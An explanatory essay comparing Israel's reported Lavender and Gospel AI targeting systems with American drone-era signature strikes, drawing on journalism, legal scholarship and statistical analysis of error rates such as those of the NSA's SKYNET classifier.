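# The comparison of Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems with drone-era signature strikes

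## What signature strikes and pattern-of-life analysis were

A signature strike is an attack on people whose behaviour fits a pattern that the attacker associates with militants, often without knowing who they are. The United States carried out such strikes, mostly with drones, in its campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban after September 11, 2001. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks, unnamed officials and inquiries into strikes that went wrong. The term came back into use in 2023 and 2024, after the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using two computer systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to nominate buildings and people in Gaza as targets. Based on those reports, some critics saw the Israeli systems as an automated version of the American practice on a larger scale.

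The other kind of American drone attack was the personality strike, an attack on an identified person already on a target list. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gave the example of the 2011 strike in Yemen on the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki. The January 2020 drone strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani at Baghdad airport was another. *Algorithmic predictions and pre-emptive violence* (Downey, 2023) contrasts the Soleimani strike with signature strikes because the attackers knew their target beforehand.

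### Pakistan and Yemen

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) campaign at first targeted named people. *Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017) dates its start to Yemen in November 2002 and its extension to Pakistan to June 2004, with a later move from named individuals to "signatures". Until early 2008, American operators had to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader before attacking. After a series of meetings among President George W. Bush's advisers, they could hit a convoy that merely looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians low. The geographer Derek Gregory collects the reporting on this change in *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations. By one account there, a CIA official told Barack Obama that the agency could see many military-age men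 associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama answered, "That's not good enough for me." He nonetheless let the practice continue in Pakistan, where it became more frequent, and in April 2012 he authorised it in Yemen.

The definition of a signature varied by country. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* cites mostly anonymous officials who said that in Pakistan it might be a training camp, a compound where unknown people were assembling a car bomb, armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, or "consorting with known militants". Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". The reported rules for Yemen were stricter and required signs of an al-Qaeda leader or of a plot against Americans, such as a truck fitted out to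 attack the embassy in Sanaa, though experts thought some strikes there had targeted local militants.

Signature strikes seem to have made up most of the campaign. Heller's *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) cites a Reuters count in which only 8% of some 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior or mid-to-high-level figures. This evidence is indirect, since the CIA could have known the names of junior fighters too. More directly, an American official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. By August 2017, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had recorded at least 3,734 strikes of all kinds, which killed between 6,562 and 9,561 people, including 753 to 1,427 civilians (cited in Suchman et al.).

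### From a routine to a target

Pattern-of-life analysis uses surveillance to establish the routines of a person or place and infer identity, role or threat from them. Analysts used video from drones that could circle for more than twelve hours at a time, and phone metadata showing which number called which, when and from where, but not what was said. From these they worked out where someone slept, whom he met, and whether a building was a home or a base. *A battle for transparency* (Serle, 2018) describes the collection as lasting many days or weeks. Signature strikes target people because of their routines, while personality strikes use routines to find someone the attacker has already chosen to target.

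The US Army investigated a February 2010 military strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and later released a redacted report that lets readers follow the reasoning from start to finish. No CIA file on a signature strike is public in that much detail. A Predator drone tracked three vehicles on a mountain road, several miles from a village that American special forces were about to search for a bomb factory. The drone's crew in Nevada worked with image analysts online in Florida and, by radio, with a controller beside the troops. As Gregory reconstructs it, the crew treated each observation as a sign of threat. Two SUVs and a pickup became a "convoy", cylindrical objects became rifles, and adolescents became "military-aged males". When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took that as a mark of the Taliban. After three hours, two helicopters attacked, killing at least 23 people and wounding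 more than a dozen. The crew saw that the victims were civilians, including women and children, only when the smoke cleared.

Three hours is much less than the days or weeks of watching that officials described for Pakistan, and the presence of troops nearby made the crew quicker to see danger. Even so, the case shows how the inference can go wrong even when no one fabricates evidence. None of the readings was absurd, and each made the next more plausible. An object is easier to take for a rifle once the crew has classed the people holding it as military-aged males in a convoy.

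Phone data can also lead forces to misidentify a named target. On 2 September 2010, in the Afghan province of Takhar, aircraft bombed a convoy to kill Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor. They instead killed Zabet Amanullah, who was working as a parliamentary candidate's election agent, and nine other campaign workers. This was a personality strike, aimed at a named person on a list after days of continuous surveillance. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, whose investigation Gregory draws on, concluded that special forces had mistaken one man for the other by relying on phone tracking and maps of contacts. "We were not tracking the names," one source told her, "we were targeting the telephones." The international force insisted that it had killed the right man.

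The journalist Gareth Porter pointed out a weakness in maps of contacts. They count calls and visits to people already on the list but do not distinguish a fellow fighter from a cousin or a mechanic. Someone with several such links was likely to be added to the list.

Leaked documents suggest that these habits extended beyond Takhar. Cora Currier, one of the reporters on those documents, told Democracy Now! in *Precisely Wrong* (2015) that the files on named targets were "heavily reliant on signals intelligence". *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) cites a leaked Pentagon report in which nearly 90% of the people killed over one five-month period were not the intended targets. That figure includes fighters who were not the intended targets, so it is not a rate of civilian deaths.

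### Hayden's remark about metadata

The best-known sentence on this subject comes from Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency (NSA) and then the CIA. He said it on 1 April 2014 at Johns Hopkins University, in a debate with the constitutional lawyer David Cole about the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. Jeffery (2014) covered the debate for the student newspaper in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Hayden was answering a statement Cole had quoted from Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer: "If you have enough metadata, you don't really need content."

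Hayden agreed with it. He said, "We kill people based on metadata. But that's not what we do with this ..." As ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) reports, he was apparently distinguishing the domestic phone records, which he said sat in a "lockbox" under strict limits, from intelligence that the agency used elsewhere. People who quote the first sentence usually drop the second. The full remark is still a striking admission from someone in a position to know, but it is narrower than the first sentence alone suggests. Hayden did not say that metadata alone was enough for a strike, or whether he meant named targets or unknown ones.

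### SKYNET

One NSA project did try to use machine learning to identify people from their metadata. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces twenty slides from June 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden. The analysts knew of a handful of phones used by couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find other phones whose users behaved similarly, among about 55 million that they had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They deliberately did not trace calls outward from the known numbers, so the search relied on similar behaviour rather than contact with the couriers.

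The model used 80 features (recorded traits or behaviours) as evidence. One was the number of cell sites a phone had used, included because couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. Ars Technica's February 2016 critique lists others, such as swapping SIM cards, travelling with the same companions and staying overnight with friends.

The analysts trained the models on seven confirmed examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity, and 100,000 randomly chosen phones that they assumed did not belong to couriers. Learning from a few confirmed cases and many unchecked ones is called positive-unlabelled learning. The first model averaged the known couriers into a single profile and scored every phone by how closely it matched. The second was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To test a model, the analysts held back one courier, trained on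 the other six, and checked how the held-back courier scored, repeating this for each of the seven.

The model flags a phone when its score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more couriers. The results below are for a threshold at which the model missed half the couriers.

| Model | Training examples | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average profile, all features | Seven known couriers | 20% |
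| Random forest | Seven known couriers | 0.18% |
| Random forest | Known couriers plus numbers from intelligence reports | 0.008% |

Even these small rates produce large numbers when applied to a whole population. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 phones. At 0.008%, the number is 4,400. The classifier's precision, meaning the share of flagged people who are actually couriers, depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not include. If there were 1,000, the best model would have caught 500 of them and flagged 4,400 other people, a precision of about 10%. The earlier random forest's precision would have been about 0.5%.

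The analysts also found that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were on the right track. This is some evidence that the model had detected something, but a person under surveillance is not necessarily a courier, and the other 479 phones remained unexplained. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera. Reporters who travel to meet militants may move in much the same way as couriers.

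Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the testing. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes him as saying that the NSA's estimate was "ridiculously optimistic" if it had trained and tested on the same records. According to the slides, the analysts did hold back each courier in turn, which partly addresses his objection. Ball did not object to random forests themselves, which he called a good algorithm in comments to SC Magazine for *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*. The sample is harder to defend, because with seven couriers a 50% miss rate rests on three or four people. If the seven moved in the same circle, the model may have learned the habits of that circle. The analysts had also kept extra numbers from the intelligence reports only if they showed "interesting" travel, which is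 close to what the model was supposed to discover.

No public document shows that SKYNET selected anyone for a strike. The slides are about finding phones and do not mention attacks. Headlines such as Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* pair the project's error rate with the drone war's death toll, but no record connects the two. It is not known what happened to the scores, and the NSA may have later refined or abandoned the method.

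### What the law of war asks of a signature

Under the law of war's rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. The rule appears in Article 48 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, notes that the International Court of Justice called it an "intransgressible" principle of customary law in 1996. A separate rule, proportionality, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack must satisfy both rules, so a low expected toll does not excuse aiming at a civilian.

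Under status-based targeting, armies may attack members of an enemy armed group for their membership, whatever they are doing at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt (2012) examines the three elements of that test: the act must threaten enough harm, cause it directly, and serve one side of the conflict against the other. In a signature strike, the attacker has no name to check against a roster, so he must establish membership or participation from observed behaviour.

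Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, asked whether the signature behind each strike, if truly present, would make the person a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that it was present. In the lecture on his article, he went through several of the 14 or more signatures then known. He considered two of them legally sufficient, within limits. The first was transporting weapons, though carrying a gun was not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen did. The second was being in a known al-Qaeda compound, though attackers could lawfully hit a mainly civilian compound only while militants were using it for military purposes.

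He rejected three others outright: being a military-aged male in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling in a truck with other armed men through territory that al-Qaeda controlled. He left "facilitating terrorist activity" open because it could mean several things. Guiding an armed group or bringing it ammunition during fighting would qualify, but recruiting, financing, or giving fighters food and lodging would not.

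Officials used a standard similar to the first rejected signature when they counted the dead. In an earlier Opinio Juris post, *Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller quoted a *New York Times* report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. This rule applied to casualty counts, not to the choice of targets, but it hid mistakes because a man whom the signature had wrongly marked would usually be recorded as a militant.

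Heller had sharper doubts about the evidence. In the UCLA lecture, he argued that confirming someone belongs to an armed group takes tracking over time, intercepted communications and human sources. Yet signature strikes, he said, mostly hit low- and middle-level militants who were unlikely to get that much attention, in areas where sources were scarce. Hayden, by contrast, wrote that the intelligence for signature strikes "always had multiple threads and deep history" and was "near encyclopedic", in an article quoted to him in 2016 on PBS News Hour's *The privacy vs. security battle reignited*. He also admitted errors, including a strike on the wrong one-legged man, and said he regretted that so little of the information was public. Without that information, nobody outside the government can check his account against Heller's.

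The United States held that the law of war governed all its signature strikes. Heller disagreed, and concluded that most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits would be unlawful outside an armed conflict, where human rights law protects people against arbitrary killing.

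## How Lavender and the Gospel are reported to select targets

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine published their account in April 2024 as *‘Lavender’* (2024). All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relied on the same interviews, which Abraham shared before publication, so it adds little independent confirmation.

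Lavender proposes people as targets, and the Gospel proposes buildings. Both are decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person formally decides.

In earlier wars, the Israeli military reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives, whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of a man's rank, find his address and learn when he was home. That was manageable for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the officers said, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were, according to a senior officer whom +972 calls B. The military turned to Lavender to identify them.

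### From surveillance to a score

According to the officers, Israel held surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Changing phones every few months or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could reportedly raise a person's score.

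Both of the man's habits would probably raise his score. They are examples of features from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division. Sariel described a "target machine" that would use hundreds or thousands of features drawn from phone contacts, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find its own. The book does not name Lavender, and the officers did not list the features the system used.

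One of Sariel's other examples was a frequent change of address. On 13 October 2023 the military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and after that, moving house did little to distinguish militants from civilians. Changing phones was similarly weak evidence. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one source told Abraham. If Lavender kept using such features without adjustment, it would have scored displaced civilians as more suspicious because of the war.

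The score probably came from positive-unlabelled learning, which the NSA's analysts had used in SKYNET. Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred this from a February 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another built on the same technology.

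Here the confirmed cases are a list of people whom analysts already regard as militants, and the unchecked cases are everyone else, including an unknown number of militants. The algorithm searches for features that are more common among people on the list than among everyone else, then scores each person by how closely they resemble those on the list. *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, describes the result as a statistical "likeness" to the known cases, converted to a scale of 1 to 100.

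Likeness to known cases is not the same thing as the probability of being a militant. The relation between the two is

P(on the list, given the features) = c × P(militant, given the features),

where c is the share of all militants who are on the list. The equation holds under two conditions. Everyone on the list must really be a militant, and the list must be a random sample of militants, so that c is the same for every kind.

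The officers' accounts cast doubt on both. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. A model trained on a rescue worker's calls and movements will give high scores to other people with similar patterns. Improving the algorithm does not correct this, because those scores are correct by the standard of the training data.

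The second condition is doubtful. B. said the military needed Lavender because Israel had not been tracking junior members. If so, its list of known militants was probably weighted towards senior ones, whose habits may be a poor guide to those of an ordinary fighter.

Once everyone has a score, "we rank the results and determine the threshold," the Unit 8200 officer said in his lecture, adding that people make the final decisions. B. said that under pressure, on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The man in Gaza City could therefore be below the threshold one day and above it the next without having done anything in between.

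Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the military defined the term more broadly, the system marked police officers and civil defence staff.

### From the list to the house

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the military allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. They no longer had to ask why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. For junior targets, staff checked only that the person was male, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" and merely stamped the approvals. Permission to bomb still depended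 on an estimate of civilian harm.

This check could not catch a man Lavender had marked by mistake. The officers said the system had wrongly marked people with the same name and nickname as an operative, relatives of militants, and people using a device that had once belonged to a militant. B. said that most of the mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The score might then be right about the phone's former owner, but the bomb would still kill the wrong person, much as American forces in Takhar had followed a phone to the wrong man.

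If the man in Gaza City passed the check, an officer could enter him in a tracking system such as "Where's Daddy?". These systems followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officers said the military preferred to attack people at home because surveillance could easily link each person to a house. Staff entered several thousand targets in the first two weeks, including the members of Hamas's special forces and everyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October, and added far more later. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

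Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this, but did not confirm how it works. It also warned that phone location data from cell towers or GPS is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building. The officers said houses sometimes collapsed on families when the target was not there.

For junior targets the military mostly used unguided bombs, which were cheaper and destroyed the whole house. One officer said the military could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks, and another put the limit at 15. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. For some senior commanders it exceeded 100. Before the war, the officers said, the military had not authorised any civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign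 against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander in that war was typically zero.

The officers' accounts of how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted are hard to reconcile. One of them, E., said that it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. Others said that the automatic use of Lavender's lists began at about that time, and one said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems several weeks later. Any estimate of how many people the system helped to kill depends on which account is right. The figure of 37,000 counts people whom Lavender marked, and none of the officers gave a figure for how many of them the military attacked, although B. spoke of "thousands".

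### The 90% figure

The reported error rate of about 10% comes from a check made before the lists were used automatically. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and concluded that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. This figure is an estimate of precision and does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the list at its peak would be wrong.

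The sample of 300 people was large enough that random sampling error would be about three percentage points either way. The result depends more on what the staff counted as correct. They applied the military's own definition of a Hamas operative, and one source called its boundary "vague". He asked whether it included someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left.

+972 describes the other 10% as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing, but the check it reports was for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and police. If the staff accepted a civil defence worker as affiliated, he counted towards the 90%. The officers did not explain what evidence the staff used. If it was the same contacts and phone records that had produced the score, the check would tend to confirm the score. The threshold also changed afterwards, and a lower threshold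 usually adds a larger share of wrongly identified people.

The totals are another reason to suspect a broad definition. If 90% of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. The Guardian noted that prewar American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. These numbers are compatible, since Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad and the estimates may have been low, but Lavender would have to have found most members of both groups, including the junior ones whom Israel had not been tracking.

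A precision of 90% is also hard to reach when a model scores a whole population. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people belong to armed groups and that a model identifies 90% of them. The table shows the results under different assumptions about the other 2.27 million.

| Illustrative assumption | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
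| Model wrongly marks 1% of non-members | 27,000 | 22,700 | 54% |
| Same model, after staff remove women (half of the wrong names) | 27,000 | 11,350 | 70% |
| Model wrongly marks 0.13% of non-members | 27,000 | about 3,000 | 90% |

A model that is right about 99% of civilians would produce a list on which nearly half the names are wrong. Checking for a male voice helps, but almost a third of the remaining names would still be wrong. For its list to be 90% correct, the model could mark only about one non-member in 760. That is possible. The NSA's slides on SKYNET gave an even lower false-alarm rate, though at a threshold that missed half the couriers. The officers did not give Lavender's false-alarm rate, so the example cannot disprove the 90% figure, but it shows how quickly precision could fall when staff lowered the threshold to get more targets.

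### The Gospel

+972 and Local Call reported on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in November 2023, about four months before the Lavender article. The Conversation says that report described a system that generates targets "almost automatically", and quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". Human Rights Watch found two articles on the Israeli military's own website, one from 2020 about a tool that closely matches the Gospel and one from 2023 that names it.

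The Gospel produces a list of structures to attack. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, says these include military sites, tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. According to current and former intelligence analysts, they also include "power targets", civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Rehak describes the system as classifying buildings by use, from private or commercial to military.

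Much less is known about how the Gospel selects buildings. Human Rights Watch thinks it likely also uses positive-unlabelled learning, but has no equivalent of the Unit 8200 lecture as evidence. If so, the confirmed cases would be buildings that analysts had already identified as military, which would again raise the question of what they counted as military. The reported figures of 37,000 names, 10% errors and 20 seconds of review all concern Lavender, so they can't be used to judge the Gospel's accuracy.

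A family home could become a target either because the Gospel listed it or because Lavender had marked a man and "Where's Daddy?" had reported that he was inside. A building could be a power target even if no militant lived there. One of the officers told Abraham that he considered it "more ethical" to target junior militants than high-rises that the military evacuated and toppled for deterrence.

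### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims. In a reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against the military advantage. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

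Some of this is compatible with the officers' accounts. They did not dispute that the written rules gave the decision to people, but they complained that in the first weeks staff had to treat the database as if it were a list of confirmed operatives. The rules required independent checks, but that does not prove anyone carried them out. The accounts of six anonymous officers are also too few to establish what happened in every targeting room.

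The IDF's denial that it uses prediction is harder to accept. The head of data science at Unit 8200 had told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a machine that rated Palestinians by their resemblance to known militants, and said it had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The denial could still be accurate if the lecture was about a different tool that the military no longer used, but the IDF's reply does not mention the lecture. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

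### The soldiers in *NAZA*

More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years. Most were intelligence officers, and all appear anonymously.

The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that intelligence officers described an AI-assisted system that identified targets with data from thousands of hacked mobile phones. They said an airstrike could follow if a child's phone picked up the words "daddy's home". This would mean listening to what people said near the phones, whereas the 2024 reports described "Where's Daddy?" as tracking the phones' location.

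Another officer, in the film, said that in hundreds of cases he had known that a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, when he cleared the strike. B. had told Abraham that in the first week officers could not really tell who was at home. Both accounts may be true of different weeks or houses, but they imply different failures, since B. described not knowing who would die and the other officer described clearing strikes when he did know.

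The 24 soldiers cannot all be counted as new witnesses in addition to the original six, because Abraham and Szor say they published some of the testimonies almost immediately in their investigative reports. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Naza* also notes that many of the film's revelations had already appeared in The Guardian, +972 and Local Call. The use of AI to mark targets and the attacks on family homes were known by April 2024. Abraham and Szor's website for the film also lists a *New York Times* investigation from December 2024, which reported that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters.

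Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the film "a false, misleading, and biased narrative", and the military issued a ten-page response (Mottram, 2026, *NAZA review*). *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the military's main points. The military said AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", because authorised intelligence officers identify the targets and operational commanders decide whether to attack. It described Lavender as a database that assists analysts and said the interviewees had mostly seen only the early intelligence stages. Its claim that AI has never independently selected targets is narrower than its 2024 statement, since a system could predict who is a militant without independently selecting anyone for attack.

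The military also denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. This denial did not address whether such numbers existed. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* cites the newspaper's earlier reporting that when the IDF sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas member, it never intends the formula to bring automatic approval. The officers who spoke to Abraham in 2024 said that in the first weeks nobody made a further case-by-case assessment for junior militants.

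## The argument that scoring is signature targeting on a larger scale

In April 2024, shortly after the Lavender article appeared, the journalist Spencer Ackerman wrote in Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, "It's an AI for Signature Strikes." Ackerman had worked on the Snowden documents, and he saw Lavender as the end result of the mass surveillance they described. Like many others, he quoted only the first half of Hayden's remark about metadata.

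He hesitated to call the killings assassinations, as he had with the CIA's signature strikes, because the attackers do not necessarily know who the target is. They attack someone who seems to "fit a pattern similar to those of known targets". Israeli officers usually knew the names and homes of the men Lavender marked, but they often had no evidence beyond the score that a man was a fighter. Lavender's use therefore resembles signature strikes more in the reason for the attack than in the target's anonymity.

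Ackerman's post is short, and other critics supply most of the reasoning. Their combined argument is that the military attacks people because they resemble known militants, judging by indirect signs such as whom they call and how they move. Officers can widen the category when they want more targets. A computer applies the category to a whole population much faster than analysts could, so junior suspects become worth attacking. The officer who approves the attack then checks the score rather than the evidence behind it.

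Few of these critics use Ackerman's term for Lavender. Andrew Fitzgerald, a media scholar, defines signature strikes in his account of the American drone programme and treats the Israeli systems as a huge expansion of data-driven killing. Most of the others only draw a parallel with the drone wars.

### Resemblance to known militants

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Gaza war*, describes how such systems learn the profile of a Hamas operative from training data and then match Palestinians to it "by degree of fit". This is close to how a drone-era signature worked, but a score is harder to check. An American official could describe a signature in words, such as armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Heller could then ask whether that conduct, if it was really happening, made someone a lawful target. He could not ask this about a score of 85, because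 it combines many traits and describes no conduct.

Fitzgerald contrasts two uses of prediction in war. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener planned an anti-aircraft gun that would predict the next position of a plane it was already tracking. A machine-learning system can instead generate a long list of new targets. "Where's Daddy?" resembles Wiener's gun because it tracks people already on a list, while Lavender, like SKYNET before it, suggests who should be on the list.

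### Association and movement as evidence

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) that American counterterrorism replaced the enemy's uniform with ethnic and behavioural profiling, so that someone could be treated as an enemy once surveillance associated them with a category of threat. She quotes Edwin Tse, a technologist at the defence company Northrop Grumman, who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Suchman objects that in practice this reduces activity to movement, and movement to whatever changes software can detect in video, leaving out the reason for a journey.

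Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, extends the criticism to Lavender. She traces a "through line" from General William Westmoreland's 1969 vision of an automated battlefield, through remote-controlled killing in the war on terror, to today's data-driven targeting. She again draws the parallel without using the term "signature strike". She argues that automation reproduces the categories built into its data, which is most dangerous when the data consist of "proxy signals, profiles and so-called patterns of life".

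The same essay quotes an opposing view from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2021 that misidentification was the biggest cause of mistaken attacks and that it was a "moral imperative" to pursue the idea that AI could reduce it. Suchman calls this magical thinking, arguing that an automated system depends on the same knowledge practices as the people it replaces. That goes a little too far, because a model can weigh many weak signs more consistently than a tired analyst, and the NSA's random forest did far better than its simple average. But a military can only find out whether a model helps by checking the results against people whose status the military knows.

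A 2021 report by JINSA, an American security think tank, found that the Israeli military had not kept records of targets that analysts examined and then rejected. Brianna Rosen, who worked on the National Security Council staff under Obama, cites the report in *Unhuman Killings*, a December 2023 article in Just Security. The algorithms had billions of pieces of intelligence on militant activity, but no examples of activity that had looked suspicious and proved innocent. If an analyst had cleared a militant's mechanic, for example, the model could not learn from that decision. The military may have started keeping such records since.

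Evidence from association is also easy to overcount, because one relationship produces several signs. In the earlier invented example of 30,000 militants among 2.3 million people, a random resident has a 1.3% chance of being a militant. Suppose that calling a known militant, sharing a WhatsApp group with him, and visiting his house are each three times as common among militants as among everyone else. If these traits were independent, someone with all three would have about a 26% chance of being a militant. If all three follow from being the known militant's brother, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the chance is about 4%.

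A good model can learn some of these overlaps, but how well Lavender does so is unknown. Fortune (2024), summarising the original reporting, said the score depended on how many characteristics a person matched. If that is literally true, the brother's one relationship would count three times.

Some of the Gospel's work fits this part of the argument poorly. The NZ Herald reports that soldiers could use its image recognition to compare years of satellite pictures for signs that Hamas had buried a rocket launcher or dug a tunnel. Disturbed ground can mislead too, but it is physical evidence of a military object and does not depend on anyone's social ties or phone data.

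### A category that officers can widen

Ackerman thinks it misleading to say that Lavender gets people wrong. In his view it "reflects the lax parameters" that its operators set, and applies them on a larger scale. He gives the example of age. One of Abraham's sources said that operatives were normally over 17, "but that was not a condition", which Ackerman treats as a parameter programmed into Lavender. The remark shows that no firm age limit applied, but not whether the limit was missing from the model or from the rules for approving its suggestions. Either way, people chose not to set one. In a later article, experts in international law and AI warfare similarly told +972 Magazine that the carnage resulted from "concerted human decisions".

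Schwarz argues that operators can define the relevant features as strictly or as loosely as they like, and that one of Lavender's key equations seems to have been "male equals militant". She likens this to an American rule under Obama that made all military-aged males potential targets. But according to the officers, Lavender did not mark people just for being male, and staff checked a person's sex only after Lavender had marked them. The Obama rule, according to the report Heller quoted, governed how officials counted the dead. Munter's description of the signature in Pakistan, which amounted to age and sex, is a better precedent.

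The threshold is stronger evidence. *The alibi of AI* (Downey, 2025) argues that people who intervene in such systems seem to expand the definition of a target more than they question it, and that "threshold values" make this easy. B., for example, described attacking at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. To widen an American signature, officials needed a new description of suspicious behaviour, which a lawyer could read. Lowering a cut-off from, say, 80 to 70 requires no new description, and nobody can tell from the number alone which kinds of people it has added.

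### From precision to pace

Supporters of drones defended them as precise. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested in 2012 that no weapon had ever been better at distinguishing terrorists from civilians. Suchman objected in a 2020 article that such claims confuse hitting the chosen target with choosing a legitimate one. In Takhar, the aircraft hit the convoy they were aiming at, but their accuracy did not show that the convoy was a legitimate target.

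Suchman cites Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures on 3,341 people killed by drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The dead included 52 high-profile targets (1.6%), 534 civilians and 190 children. The remaining 2,565 (77%) are listed only as "other". Many of them may have been militants, but a missile's accuracy doesn't show whether the person it hit was one.

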